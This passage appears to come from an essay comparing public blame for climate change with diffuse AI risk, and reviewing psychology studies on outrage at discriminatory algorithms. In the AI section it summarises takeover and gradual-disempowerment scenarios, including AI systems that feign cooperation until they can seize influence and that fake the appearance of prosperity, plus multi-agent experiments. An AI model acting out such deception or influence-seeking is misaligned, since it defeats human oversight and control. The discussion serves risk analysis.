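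Stojanov and colleagues suggest that believing in a secret, malicious group gives people little comfort. They also distinguish conspiracy theories from ordinary suspicions of corruption, which are far more plausible. Blaming an oil company for pollution is more like an ordinary suspicion, so their results do not directly contradict the scapegoating experiments, but they do undermine the broader idea that people who feel helpless will believe in almost any villain. Rothschild and colleagues also think a scapegoat has to seem capable of the harm. In their third experiment, students rated oil companies' contribution to climate change at 4.78 out of 6 and that of the Amish, a religious community known for avoiding modern technology, at 1.93.

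### Campaigns over what oil companies knew

In October 2008 the oil company Chevron put up advertisements around public transport stops in Washington, D.C., showing friendly faces with captions such as "I will use less energy". Six months later, activists added the words "while Chevron pollutes". *Guilt and Shame in U.S. Climate Change Communication* (Jacquet, 2017) uses this episode to distinguish two ways of assigning responsibility. Guilt works only on individuals, because it requires a conscience, and messages about guilt mostly target people who use fossil fuels. Campaigners can also direct shame at the companies that produce those fuels, since shame requires an audience.

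Campaigners mainly accuse oil companies of knowing about the danger and misleading the public, and seldom need to claim that the companies want to warm the planet. The accusation gives people a deliberate wrong to be angry about, even though the warming is a side effect. Markowitz and Shariff's point about blameless drivers can be true even if a company that deceived those drivers is a culprit.

The charge is older than Gilbert's article. In 1991 the *New York Times* used documents from the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, to reveal a plan by coal-burning companies to "reposition global warming as theory". In 2004 Greenpeace launched an online database of ExxonMobil's funding for climate denial, and in 2006 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, publicly criticised the company. ExxonMobil promised in 2008 to stop this funding but, according to Jacquet, broke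 the promise. Around the same time, it and the conglomerate Koch Industries began to channel money through organisations that let donors stay anonymous. Shaming changed the companies' behaviour, partly by making them more secretive.

Some local governments blame oil companies for climate change and have taken them to court. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy over the local effects of climate change. The companies asked the US Supreme Court to end the case, and the court heard arguments on 5 October 2026. Kusnetz (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* that more than two dozen similar claims could depend on the ruling. Those claims accuse companies of misleading the public and obstructing efforts to cut emissions.

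The companies say that letting the Boulder case proceed would allow juries to make energy policy, according to Law360's *Oil Cos. Insist High Court Must End Colo. Climate Suit*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on climate change, accuses the industry of deception and of trying to divert attention from it. After the hearing, Drugmand (2026) thought some justices were sceptical of the companies' broad constitutional arguments (*Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*), while Ford (2026) thought the case could go either way (*The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*). A win for Boulder at this stage would let the case continue, but would not establish that the companies are liable.

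In October 2021 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 American adults for the *Guardian*, VICE News and Covering Climate Now, a journalism project. Sixty per cent said that oil and gas companies were completely or mostly responsible for global warming, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 blame oil companies for climate change*. Yet YouGov's *Climate Crimes Poll* (2021) shows that only 36 per cent included climate change among their five most important issues. Finding a culprit had evidently not been enough to make the climate a leading concern.

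Sixty per cent of Democrats but only 20 per cent of Republicans called the companies "completely responsible", according to Truthout's *Here's How Conservatives Can Be Convinced to Blame Big Oil*. The *Guardian*'s story, reposted by e-mc2.gr, has a less hopeful headline, *Fossil fuel messaging has won over Republican voters, poll reveals*. Nearly two-thirds of Republicans thought the companies were at least somewhat responsible. But even after learning that companies had knowingly misled the public about their products' effect on the climate, most Republicans did not want the public or the government to hold the companies accountable.

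These Republicans had heard about a culprit and a deliberate wrong, the two things that climate change supposedly lacks, and most still did not want anyone to act on it. Their refusal is more striking because people often go along with what an interviewer has just told them.

### Whether blame leads to action

Experiments can test whether blaming someone makes people do more, which polls cannot. In their third experiment, Rothschild and colleagues gave each of 64 students one of the earlier articles, which attributed climate change either to young Americans or to unknown causes. Each student then answered questions about either oil companies or the Amish, and finally rated how willing they were to help reduce global warming, for example by giving a short talk at a primary school.

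| Explanation for climate change | Willingness to act after judging oil companies (1–6) | Willingness to act after judging the Amish (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Young Americans | 2.74 | 3.57 |
| Unknown causes | 3.32 | 2.89 |

Among students who had read that their own age group was responsible, those who could blame oil companies were less willing to help. They also felt less guilty, which accounted for part of the difference. Among students who had read that the cause was unknown, those with a plausible culprit were slightly more willing to help, but this difference was not significant. Having a culprit to blame may therefore discourage only people who already feel at fault. Each group had about 16 students, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain.

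In *Playing the blame game* (Mayer and Kohl, 2024), students read nearly identical messages that blamed either consumers or manufacturers for plastic waste, then gave their views on a five-point scale. The researchers removed students who failed an attention check or read too fast, which left 113 of the original 310.

| What students rated | Message blamed consumers | Message blamed manufacturers |
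|---|---|---|
| Support for regulating consumers | 3.68 | 4.10 |
| Support for regulating manufacturers | 4.64 | 4.71 |
| Intention to use less plastic | 4.03 | 3.91 |

Only the first difference was significant. Students who read that consumers were to blame were less willing to have the government hold consumers accountable, which looks like defensiveness. But the reported p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This was also one of several comparisons. The study had no neutral message, so the consumer message may have reduced support or the manufacturer message may have increased it.

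Blaming manufacturers did not noticeably increase support for regulating them or make plastic waste seem more serious. Support for regulation was already close to the maximum of 5 in both groups, so it had little room to rise. The experiment gives no evidence that naming a corporate culprit helps, but it was not well suited to detecting such an effect.

A 2013 experiment that Mayer and Kohl describe is more encouraging for campaigners. Americans who read a news story blaming China for climate change were more concerned about it, and more supportive of domestic and global climate policies, than those who read a story blaming the United States. But the comparison was with blaming the readers' own country, which may have put them on the defensive, so the experiment does not show that blaming China works better than blaming nobody.

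Blaming people for their own behaviour sometimes works too. In a Canadian national park, a sign telling visitors that their feet had trampled the vegetation kept more of them on the trail than a sign that only asked them to stay on it. Korean restaurant owners were more willing to reduce air pollution after reading a message that blamed local sources, including commercial cooking, than after one that blamed China. In both cases, the people at fault could easily do something about the harm, whereas an American driver who feels guilty about climate change can do much less about it.

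In essay-writing experiments published in 2016, researchers asked 1,215 affiliates of the National Audubon Society, an American conservation group, to write a short paragraph. Some wrote about how they personally caused climate change, some about how it is "collectively" caused by things like transport and heating, and some about their daily routine. Each had a one in a hundred chance of winning $100 and decided in advance how much of the prize to give to Audubon's climate work.

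Those who wrote about collective causes pledged $5.55 more on average than those who wrote about their routine, an increase of 7 per cent. Writing about personal causes made no significant difference. In a second experiment, with 304 members of the general public, the collective group pledged about $7 more than the personal group, an increase of nearly 50 per cent. Most of these participants returned for a second survey, typically two days later, and the gap was still $6.80. In a third experiment, people who wrote about collective causes were also more likely than those who wrote about personal causes to say they would cut their own emissions.

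The collective essay didn't name a culprit. It asked people to think about cars, planes and heating, and they gave more. In the one experiment that measured fear and anxiety, it also increased both more than the other two essays did. If the lack of a culprit were a serious obstacle to action, the collective essay should have raised little money. However, none of the essays was about an oil company that lied, and such an essay might have raised even more. Most participants also already believed in climate change.

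Hardly any of these experiments measured outrage directly. The closest measure is the blame scale in the scapegoating experiments, which included a question about punishment. Students in those experiments blamed companies more under some conditions, but being able to blame a company never significantly increased their willingness to act.

### Objections to naming a villain

Critics worry that blaming others lets people excuse themselves too easily. Schmitt (2019), in *Scapegoat Ecology*, describes a kind of environmental writing that singles out an offender, reassures readers of their own commitment to the environment and excuses them from doing more. Rothschild and Keefer (2017), in *A Cleansing Fire*, argue that outrage at someone else can relieve people's own guilt. The third scapegoating experiment supports this worry, but only for people who had first been made to feel guilty.

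People may also blame the wrong culprit. In research on the hardships of working-class Americans (*Displacing blame over the ingroup's harming of a disadvantaged group*), Rothschild, Landau and colleagues conclude that people can direct outrage at illegal immigrants to shift blame away from their own group. Campaigners who encourage people to look for a culprit cannot be sure those people will choose the one the evidence supports.

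Even a well-chosen target can distract from the larger problem. If ExxonMobil closed tomorrow, most of its customers would buy petrol from its rivals. While critics focused on ExxonMobil's payments to groups that deny climate change, Koch Industries was giving those groups more, according to reports by Greenpeace and others that Jacquet cites. Blaming an industry may also deepen party divisions. Republicans in the YouGov poll were much less willing than Democrats to blame it, though the poll doesn't show whether campaigns widened that gap.

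Campaigners can reply that industry started the argument over blame. Examples include Chevron's advertisements and Keep America Beautiful, which drink and packaging companies set up in 1953 and which told Americans that "People start pollution. People can stop it." Mayer and Kohl add that BP popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint in the early 2000s. If companies are already telling people to blame themselves, campaigners who say nothing about companies are not being neutral.

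Jacquet also argues that consumer guilt tends to produce small gestures. In a survey of more than 500 Americans, people thought turning off the lights was the best way to save energy, although driving accounts for far more of their emissions. In another study, households that received weekly reports on their water use cut it by about 6 per cent but increased their electricity use by roughly the same percentage. Campaigners could add that lawsuits like Boulder's seek compensation and don't require any company to close. If deception delayed climate policy, exposing it might also help remove one cause of the delay, even if people kept buying petrol.

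An enemy might also help to keep a movement going. PsyPost's *New psychology research indicates hatred toward collective entities inspires meaning in life* describes research by Elnakouri and colleagues with 847 participants, suggesting that hating a group or institution can make people's lives feel more meaningful. That could help keep a committed activist involved, but persuading an undecided voter to accept a carbon tax is a very different task.

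The campaigners' best historical example is leaded petrol. Governments got rid of it by changing the rules for the companies that made it, not by making motorists feel guilty. But this example supports regulating producers more than it supports public anger at them, because a government can regulate a company without anyone thinking it is wicked.

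## AI dangers with no single agent behind them

Premise 4 is that people will not think anyone intends diffuse AI risk. How plausible this is depends on what the danger is and how much of it people would see. Most of the literature describes imagined futures, but researchers have recently begun to test small groups of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

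People who write about AI risk often divide it into misuse, such as a criminal faking a politician's voice, and accidents, such as a self-driving car crashing because it misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this division leaves out structural risk, which comes from the way a technology changes the situation in which people compete. Railways, for example, ran as intended and nobody misused them, but some historians think they helped cause the First World War because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all.

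Harm from misuse or an accident would usually have been much less likely if one person had behaved differently, whereas a structural risk would have stayed about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. They also mention climate change as a bad outcome that can happen "without anyone necessarily wanting or intending" it.

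Competition can contribute to a harm that still has obvious culprits. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off its emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to show how incentives cause accidents, but people could still blame the engineers, the chief executive or Uber.

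### Measurable goals and competition

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with the difference between what people want and what they can measure. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade someone to vote for a candidate than to help them work out whether they should. People can pursue a measurable goal by trial and error, and machine learning lets them try an enormous number of strategies. This creates optimisation pressure, a steady push towards whatever scores well.

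At first the score and the real aim improve together, but later the score can improve at the expense of the aim. Police who are supposed to reduce complaints may suppress them, and companies that maximise profit may manipulate their customers. Christiano expects people to notice such problems for a while and correct the measures. Eventually, he thinks, the whole system becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and the many AI systems pursuing simple goals work against large attempts to repair it.

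In the second part of his scenario, training produces some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, because a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well until it can stop cooperating. This part ends in a sudden breakdown and is close to an AI takeover, so only the first part is diffuse AI risk.

Competition has a larger role in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. Critch gives the example of a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and he catches up. It hardly matters who walks in front.

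In Critch's main story, the "production web", companies adopt software that can manage their staff, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another. They sell people plenty of cheap goods but eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live. Software replaces managers first in one version of the story and engineers first in another, and in a third, banks automate to avoid losing their business. Every version ends the same way because companies face the same pressure to produce, and fixing one AI system or closing one company would not remove that pressure.

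### An example with ten insurers

A simple market shows how people can lose control without anyone wanting them to. Suppose that ten home insurers each earn $10 million a year, and that human staff set the prices and decide the claims. The owners judge the managers by profit. An AI system can do the work faster, and an insurer that hands over its decisions gains $3 million. All of this comes from its nine rivals, which lose a third of a million each. If *k* rivals have already switched, an insurer's profit in millions of dollars is

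10 − *k*/3 if its staff stay in charge, or 13 − *k*/3 if it switches.

Switching therefore pays an insurer $3 million more, whatever the others do. The last insurer to hold out would earn $7 million. But once all ten have switched, each earns 13 − 9/3 = $10 million, which is what it earned before any of them switched.

The change can happen gradually. At first, staff approve every decision the AI makes. Approval takes time, so one insurer starts checking only large claims, and the others copy it. The AI then finds by trial and error that a longer claim form raises profits, because some customers give up. Nobody asked for this, and the people who might have noticed no longer read the claims. A customer with an unusual case can't find anyone with the authority to make an exception. Any one board could put its staff back in charge, but it would lose $3 million a year, and nine-tenths of the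 market would not change.

Each manager in this example makes a sensible choice for the firm and can truthfully say that refusing would have changed little. A rule binding all ten insurers would cost them nothing in the example, but a real one probably would cost something, because automation also creates wealth. If the AI made insurance cheaper, a ban would leave customers paying more, and a country that imposed one might lose business to a country that didn't. Cost could slow the response to AI, as it seems to have slowed the response to climate change.

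### From companies to whole societies

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. People influence all three deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century.

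If AI does most of the work, less money will go to workers, and companies will have less reason to make what workers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits may come to resemble some oil-rich states, which depend less on their citizens and so have less need to listen to them. Human soldiers and police can refuse an order to attack a crowd, but a government with automated forces might not need their consent.

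Kulveit and colleagues also think protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. If the state supports everyone who loses a job, citizens come to depend on the state while the state depends less on them. They believe humanity's loss of influence could become permanent and even lead to extinction, and they write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive with accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as in the thought experiment where a superintelligent AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible kills everyone so that nobody can switch it off. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken institutions over time until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover.

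The smaller disruptions Kasirzadeh describes include propaganda and cyberattacks, which have culprits. A series of crimes could therefore add up to a collapse that none of the criminals intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, but people living through Kasirzadeh's version would have many wrongdoers to be angry with.

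### What happens when AI agents share something

Experiments have now measured the harm AI agents can do to a group when none of them is trying to harm it. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) created 77 situations in which several users need the same limited resource. They compared one agent acting for everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The table shows the results for two Claude models in three of the four settings, as percentages of the best achievable outcome.

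| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers' queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic's appointment calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group activities such as meals and trips, and one user had a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

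The teams failed for different reasons. As the number of researchers sharing a computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the fourth setting, another agent had nearly always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but the message often arrived after the order was placed.

A single agent not only has no rivals but also sees every user's request, so the results do not isolate the effect of competing interests. Many of the failures were also easy to fix. Three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic team from 71 to 95 per cent, well above the single agent. Adding a lead agent told to create the most value also made teams of four and eight better than a single agent at sharing the computing budget. But Paliskara and colleagues point out that people's agents may meet where there is no such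 leader. Putting one AI in charge of everyone's affairs would also worry people who fear an AI takeover.

A problem can come from how AI agents are combined, even when nothing is wrong with any one of them. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and in others each saw a different one. Across the whole experiment, both kinds of group received the same set of instructions, and only the grouping differed. With the model Sol, groups with different numbers completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 5.12 for groups with a common number. The numbers made no difference with another model, Haiku. Reading one Sol agent's instructions would not have revealed which kind of group it was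 in.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of a GPT model choose between two roads each day. A road's travel time was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers using it, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average was 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers would probably see the message and switch, about 96 per cent of the agents took the same road, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

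With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would need only 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, but hardly any switched, even after 100 rounds. Groups of people who saw the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split between the roads. Two other families of AI models also avoided the emptier road more after the warning, but they did not crowd onto one road and stay there.

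The more likely explanation for this result is that copies of the same model respond similarly. Competition does not explain it, because the agents' choices were bad for the agents themselves, whereas each insurer gains by switching. Widespread use of a few models could therefore cause harm even where firms are not under pressure to cut corners.

*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, is closer to the case of the insurers. It found that agents with individual safety training can still behave badly as a group. Paliskara and colleagues describe the setting as simulated consulting and software firms. If real firms face the same trade-off between effectiveness and alignment, they will have a commercial reason to use the less safe arrangement. The harms in all of these experiments, though, are on the scale of wasted computing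 time or a missed appointment, which is far less serious than humanity losing control of its future.

### Objections to the scenarios

The most common reason for doubt is that new technology has usually made people better off, and workers who lost one kind of job have found others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so economies still needed people for the rest. The disagreement is about whether AI will be able to do nearly all human work more cheaply than people can. If it won't, people will keep much of the influence that comes from being needed.

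Carl Shulman, a researcher, argued in the comments on Christiano's post that the slow stage would not last. If AI systems still did roughly what people wanted, people would use them to build better ones and to undo harms such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If people had already lost the ability to undo the harm, AI systems would take nearly complete control. Christiano had already accepted that a robot takeover would follow soon, perhaps within about a year. He concentrated on the slow stage because he thought it was people's last chance to prevent disaster, and he expected people using common sense to put the "blame" there. He also thought people were more likely than not to avoid catastrophe.

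This exchange matters for the comparison with climate change. If Shulman is right, diffuse AI risk would soon become either a problem that people solve or a danger with a very visible enemy. It would lack a culprit only briefly, though that might be the only time when a response could work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to question, because mass unemployment could lead to riots or to a government that bans automation, and an economic collapse could leave nobody able to pay for new data centres. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect governments that hold back to fall behind those that don't, and they think AI could help states prevent protests. Their argument is plausible for countries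 in fierce competition, but it gives no reason to think progress would survive a crisis that hit all of them at once.

Critch's story has a different weakness. If each company's AI does what its owners want, it is hard to see why it would keep producing while they ran out of water. Perhaps the owners told it to stop consulting them because consultation was slow and their rivals had given it up. That explains how owners could lose track of what their companies are doing, but not why an AI that still did what they wanted would let them die. Extinction in this scenario seems to require AI systems that have stopped serving their owners, which brings it closer to a takeover, while a loss of human influence requires much less.

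### Whether people would notice

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they answer "Not necessarily." They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and they warn of harms that people may not "even recognize in advance".

Christiano thinks there "may not be any discrete point" at which most people recognise that things have gone wrong. Much of the public would have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong" and might demand reform, but he thinks the reforms would be badly aimed. Educated elites would be unsure whether the situation was good or bad, because people really would be getting richer for a while.

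In Critch's stories, people eventually realise "with collective certainty" that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on the companies too much to stop them. In the fastest version, automated organisations give away houses, and most people feel that humanity has "won the lottery".

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to a boiling frog, an image that fits Gilbert's point about gradual change.

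In these explanations, people respond too little or too late because life seems to be improving, because the system is too complicated to understand, or because stopping it would mean giving up too much. None of these reasons depends on the lack of a culprit, so having one would help only in part. If Christiano is right that AI systems would learn to produce the appearance of prosperity, even people determined to find someone to blame would have trouble showing that harm had occurred.

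### How far the climate comparison holds

The table shows how four dangers score on the four meanings of "agentless" and on Gilbert's four features. Intent is on both lists, so it appears only once. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and people may see the dangers differently.

| | Climate change | Diffuse AI risk | AI takeover | Misuse by a criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone intend the harm? | No, on most accounts | No | Yes, the AI | Yes |
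| Is there an identifiable culprit? | Disputed | Disputed | The AI, its makers or both | Yes, though perhaps not caught |
| Did humans cause it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, by building the AI | Yes |
| Is anything visibly acting? | No | Partly: single chatbots, but not the overall process | Yes | Often |
| Does it offend moral feelings? | Little, according to Gilbert | In places, such as romances with chatbots | Probably | Yes |
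| Is it near in time? | Partly: some harm now, more later | Partly: early forms now, the worst uncertain | Disputed | Yes |
| Is it sudden? | Mostly gradual | Gradual, perhaps with a collapse at the end | Yes | Yes |

Climate change and diffuse AI risk are closely alike in that no one intends the harm and no single agent is to blame. Both are side effects of things people value, and countries can free-ride on both, with no government above them to impose a common rule. Zwetsloot and Dafoe nevertheless cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence that countries can cooperate on unintended harms from technology.

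The two threats differ most in speed. Warming builds up over decades. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Critch, who saw a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI in a way that led to human extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. This is one researcher's unusually gloomy guess. But even a much milder version would happen within the careers of people now working, who would have less reason to dismiss it as a problem for their grandchildren. Rapid change could make people more alarmed, or it could leave them too little time to become alarmed.

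Responsibility is also more concentrated for AI. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but a few well-known companies build the leading AI models, and some of them have looked for this kind of harm in advance. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published Shen and colleagues' findings on its research blog, and one of the three researchers behind *Worse Together* works there. Such a company could not later claim that it had no warning, so the public might well blame it as people blamed Knobe's chairman. But campaigners have mainly accused oil companies of deception, and that charge would be harder to make against a company that had published the evidence of danger. AI developers could also blame the firms that use their models, much as oil companies point to motorists.

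Scientists can measure the planet's temperature, but there is no agreed measure of how much influence people have lost to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking things like the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. Without such a measure, people may argue for years about whether anything is wrong, and may also become less able to act on the answer. A hotter climate leaves people able to vote and strike, whereas gradual disempowerment would weaken both powers, so public alarm might achieve less if it came late.

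## How people react to harm done by an algorithm

Psychologists have compared how people react when an algorithm treats people unfairly with how they react when a person does the same thing. On average, people are less outraged by the algorithm. This supports premise 1 on outrage, but the difference is modest and does not always extend to the company that uses the algorithm. The wrongs studied are also much smaller than humanity slowly losing its influence to AI, and nobody can yet measure how people would react to that.

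### The algorithmic outrage deficit

Amazon once built a program to screen job applications. It marked down applicants whose CVs contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the program and said it had never used it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies based on this case. They tested for an "algorithmic outrage deficit", meaning lower outrage when an algorithm rather than a person does the same wrong.

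Most of the studies use a fictional technology company, AeonTech, that hires almost no women as software engineers. Auditors trace the problem to the first stage of hiring. At that stage, either a self-learning algorithm or a human resources specialist rates each applicant from one to five stars, and rates women lower than men. In Study 1, participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist and about twice as objective, although both had done the same thing.

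For Study 2, Bigman and colleagues recruited 804 Americans and analysed the answers of 770. To measure outrage, they asked participants how strongly they agreed that the discriminatory actions made them angry, outraged and disgusted.

| Average agreement (0–100) | Algorithm | Human specialist |
|---|---|---|
| It, or the specialist, was prejudiced against women | 59.4 | 74.7 |
| It, or the specialist, intended not to hire women | 54.1 | 74.8 |
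| The actions are outrageous | 61.1 | 73.4 |

Perceived prejudice statistically accounted for the entire 12.3-point gap in outrage. The analysis predicts that people who saw equal prejudice in the algorithm and the specialist would feel almost equal outrage.

Prejudice is a motive, which is different from intent. A recruiter might intend to hire only men because he dislikes women, or because he thinks customers prefer to deal with men. When Bigman and colleagues tested both explanations in one analysis, prejudice accounted for about two and a half times as much of the gap as intent did. So people may have been calmer about the algorithm mainly because it had no prejudice against women, and only partly because it had no intent to exclude them. The terrorists and dictators in Gilbert's examples both intend harm and hate their victims.

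Surprisingly, participants on average leaned slightly towards agreeing that a program for sorting CVs had intended not to hire women. Some may have meant this loosely, as people do when they say a printer refuses to work. Still, these participants saw some intent even in simple office software, whereas premise 4 is that people will not see intent behind diffuse AI risk.

The first 240 people recruited for Study 2 showed no significant difference in outrage, so the researchers recruited more. Adding participants after an inconclusive result makes a false positive more likely, but the outrage deficit is unlikely to be one, because five further experiments also found it. The deficit was largest, at 0.80 standard deviations, among 122 people who read about racial discrimination, and smallest, at 0.26, in a sample of 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. Larger samples give more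 reliable estimates, so the typical deficit is probably closer to 0.26.

### Judging the company

People cannot meaningfully punish an algorithm, so their view of the company matters more for politics. In Study 3, 458 people first read only that AeonTech screened applicants with an algorithm or a specialist, and rated their outrage at the company's hiring practices. They rated it again after learning about the discrimination.

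| Outrage at the company (0–100) | Company uses an algorithm | Company uses a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the discrimination | 23.6 | 11.4 |
| After learning of it | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| Increase | 40.9 | 48.7 |

Outrage increased less for the algorithm, as Bigman and colleagues had predicted. But people disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, and by the end they were at least as outraged at the company that used one, though the final difference was not significant. If outrage leads to boycotts or new laws, the effect presumably depends on how angry people are rather than how much angrier they have become, so on this evidence using an algorithm did not protect the company.

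In Study 4, participants compared two companies that had discriminated, one using an algorithm and the other a human specialist. They rated the company with the algorithm slightly lower for blame, anger and deserved punishment (54.4 out of 100, against 59.7). Other participants read that the two companies hired unusually many women, and they gave the company with the algorithm less credit for it.

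In Study 8, 225 men judging a lawsuit against AeonTech rated the company's liability at 49.1 when an algorithm had discriminated and 66.6 when a specialist had. This gap is larger, but it was almost guaranteed by the question, because participants had read that the women suing needed to prove intentional prejudice. American law also allows some claims over hiring practices that unintentionally disadvantage women, but the study did not ask about those.

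Study 5 asked 155 employees of financial technology companies in Norway to imagine that the discrimination had happened at their own firm. They were slightly less outraged when the culprit was an algorithm (6.16 out of 7) than when it was a man called Mr Davie (6.60). The gap was larger among those who said they knew more about AI and absent among those who said they knew little. Ignorance of how algorithms work therefore doesn't seem to explain the weaker outrage. If anything, public outrage might fall as people learn more about AI, although the sample was small and participants rated their own knowledge.

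The same employees also said how worried they would be about the discrimination, whether the company should get rid of the algorithm or Mr Davie, and whether it should apologise, hold an audit and try to hire more women. None of these answers differed significantly between the algorithm and Mr Davie. A study of this size could easily miss a small difference, but the pattern fits Böhm and Pfister's finding that having someone to blame affects outrage more than worry. It also suggests that people can want the same remedy while feeling less angry.

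### Adding a culprit

If the deficit arises because people see no bad motive, it should disappear when the people behind the algorithm seem to have one. Study 6 tested this with 783 people in the United States and Canada, who imagined that the discrimination had happened at Amazon. Some read that an outside software company had written the algorithm. In one version, men had founded the company, 95 per cent of its programmers were men, it paid women less, and it had a reputation for being hostile to female employees. In another, women had founded it and it treated both sexes equally.

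| Who or what rated the applicants | Perceived prejudice (1–7) | Outrage (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| A human specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from the sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with no mention of its makers | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from the egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The algorithm caused as much outrage as the man when the company behind it had a reputation for sexism, although the story did not say that the programmers had set out to exclude women from Amazon. A good reputation for the makers lowered outrage by more than half a point, even though the algorithm treated women just as badly.

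Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that people's dislike of the sexist company may simply have coloured their view of everything connected with it. The company also underpaid its own staff, and participants may have been angry about that too. Either way, if people know something discreditable about whoever made the software, they soon have someone to blame for the harm it does. The oil companies' record of deception may have similarly given climate campaigners a culprit. An AI company with a good reputation could therefore face less outrage than a disliked rival for the same harm.

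A company can become a culprit through its choice of algorithm. Vancompernolle Vromman, Hericher and colleagues (2026), in *Is It Fair to be Accurate?*, ran three experiments about a company choosing between two algorithms for hiring or dismissing staff. One is more accurate but biased by gender, and the other is fair but less accurate. Choosing the biased algorithm led people to condemn the company more and to speak badly of it. Such a company resembles Knobe's chairman, and people can condemn it without thinking that it hates women.

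### Adding a mind

Study 7 left out the algorithm's makers and varied how human it seemed. Some of the 737 Americans read that the algorithm was "just like a human being", with tastes, opinions and preferences formed by reading past applications. The others read that it was a tool that carried out calculations, like a supercomputer. In both versions, the algorithm gave women lower ratings.

| Average rating (0–100) | Described as humanlike | Described as a tool |
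|---|---|---|
| Resembles a human | 40.2 | 19.9 |
| Prejudiced | 59.8 | 46.4 |
| Outrage | 51.8 | 52.1 |

The humanlike description made the algorithm seem considerably more prejudiced but did not change outrage. Bigman and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. By their estimate, greater perceived prejudice raised outrage by about nine points, and something else about the humanlike description lowered it by nearly the same amount. They suggest the decrease occurred because people trust humanlike machines more and forgive them more readily, as other research has found, but they did not measure trust or forgiveness in this study.

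A simpler explanation is that perceived prejudice does not cause much outrage at a machine. People who are already outraged may be more inclined to call an algorithm sexist, which would link the two ratings even if perceived prejudice had no effect on outrage. That would explain why making the algorithm seem more prejudiced did not change outrage. It would also weaken the conclusion of Study 2, which relied on the same kind of statistical link. Study 6 is better evidence that motive matters, because outrage itself changed in that study.

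Together, Studies 6 and 7 suggest that people need a human culprit, or at least an organisation, before software outrages them as much as a person does. This counts somewhat against the expectation that an AI takeover would cause alarm because the machine has a mind of its own. But CV-sorting software, even with opinions, is very different from a hostile superintelligence, and even the humanlike version scored only 40 out of 100 for resembling a human. The study also measured outrage, whereas a powerful machine might mainly frighten people.

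### Contrary results

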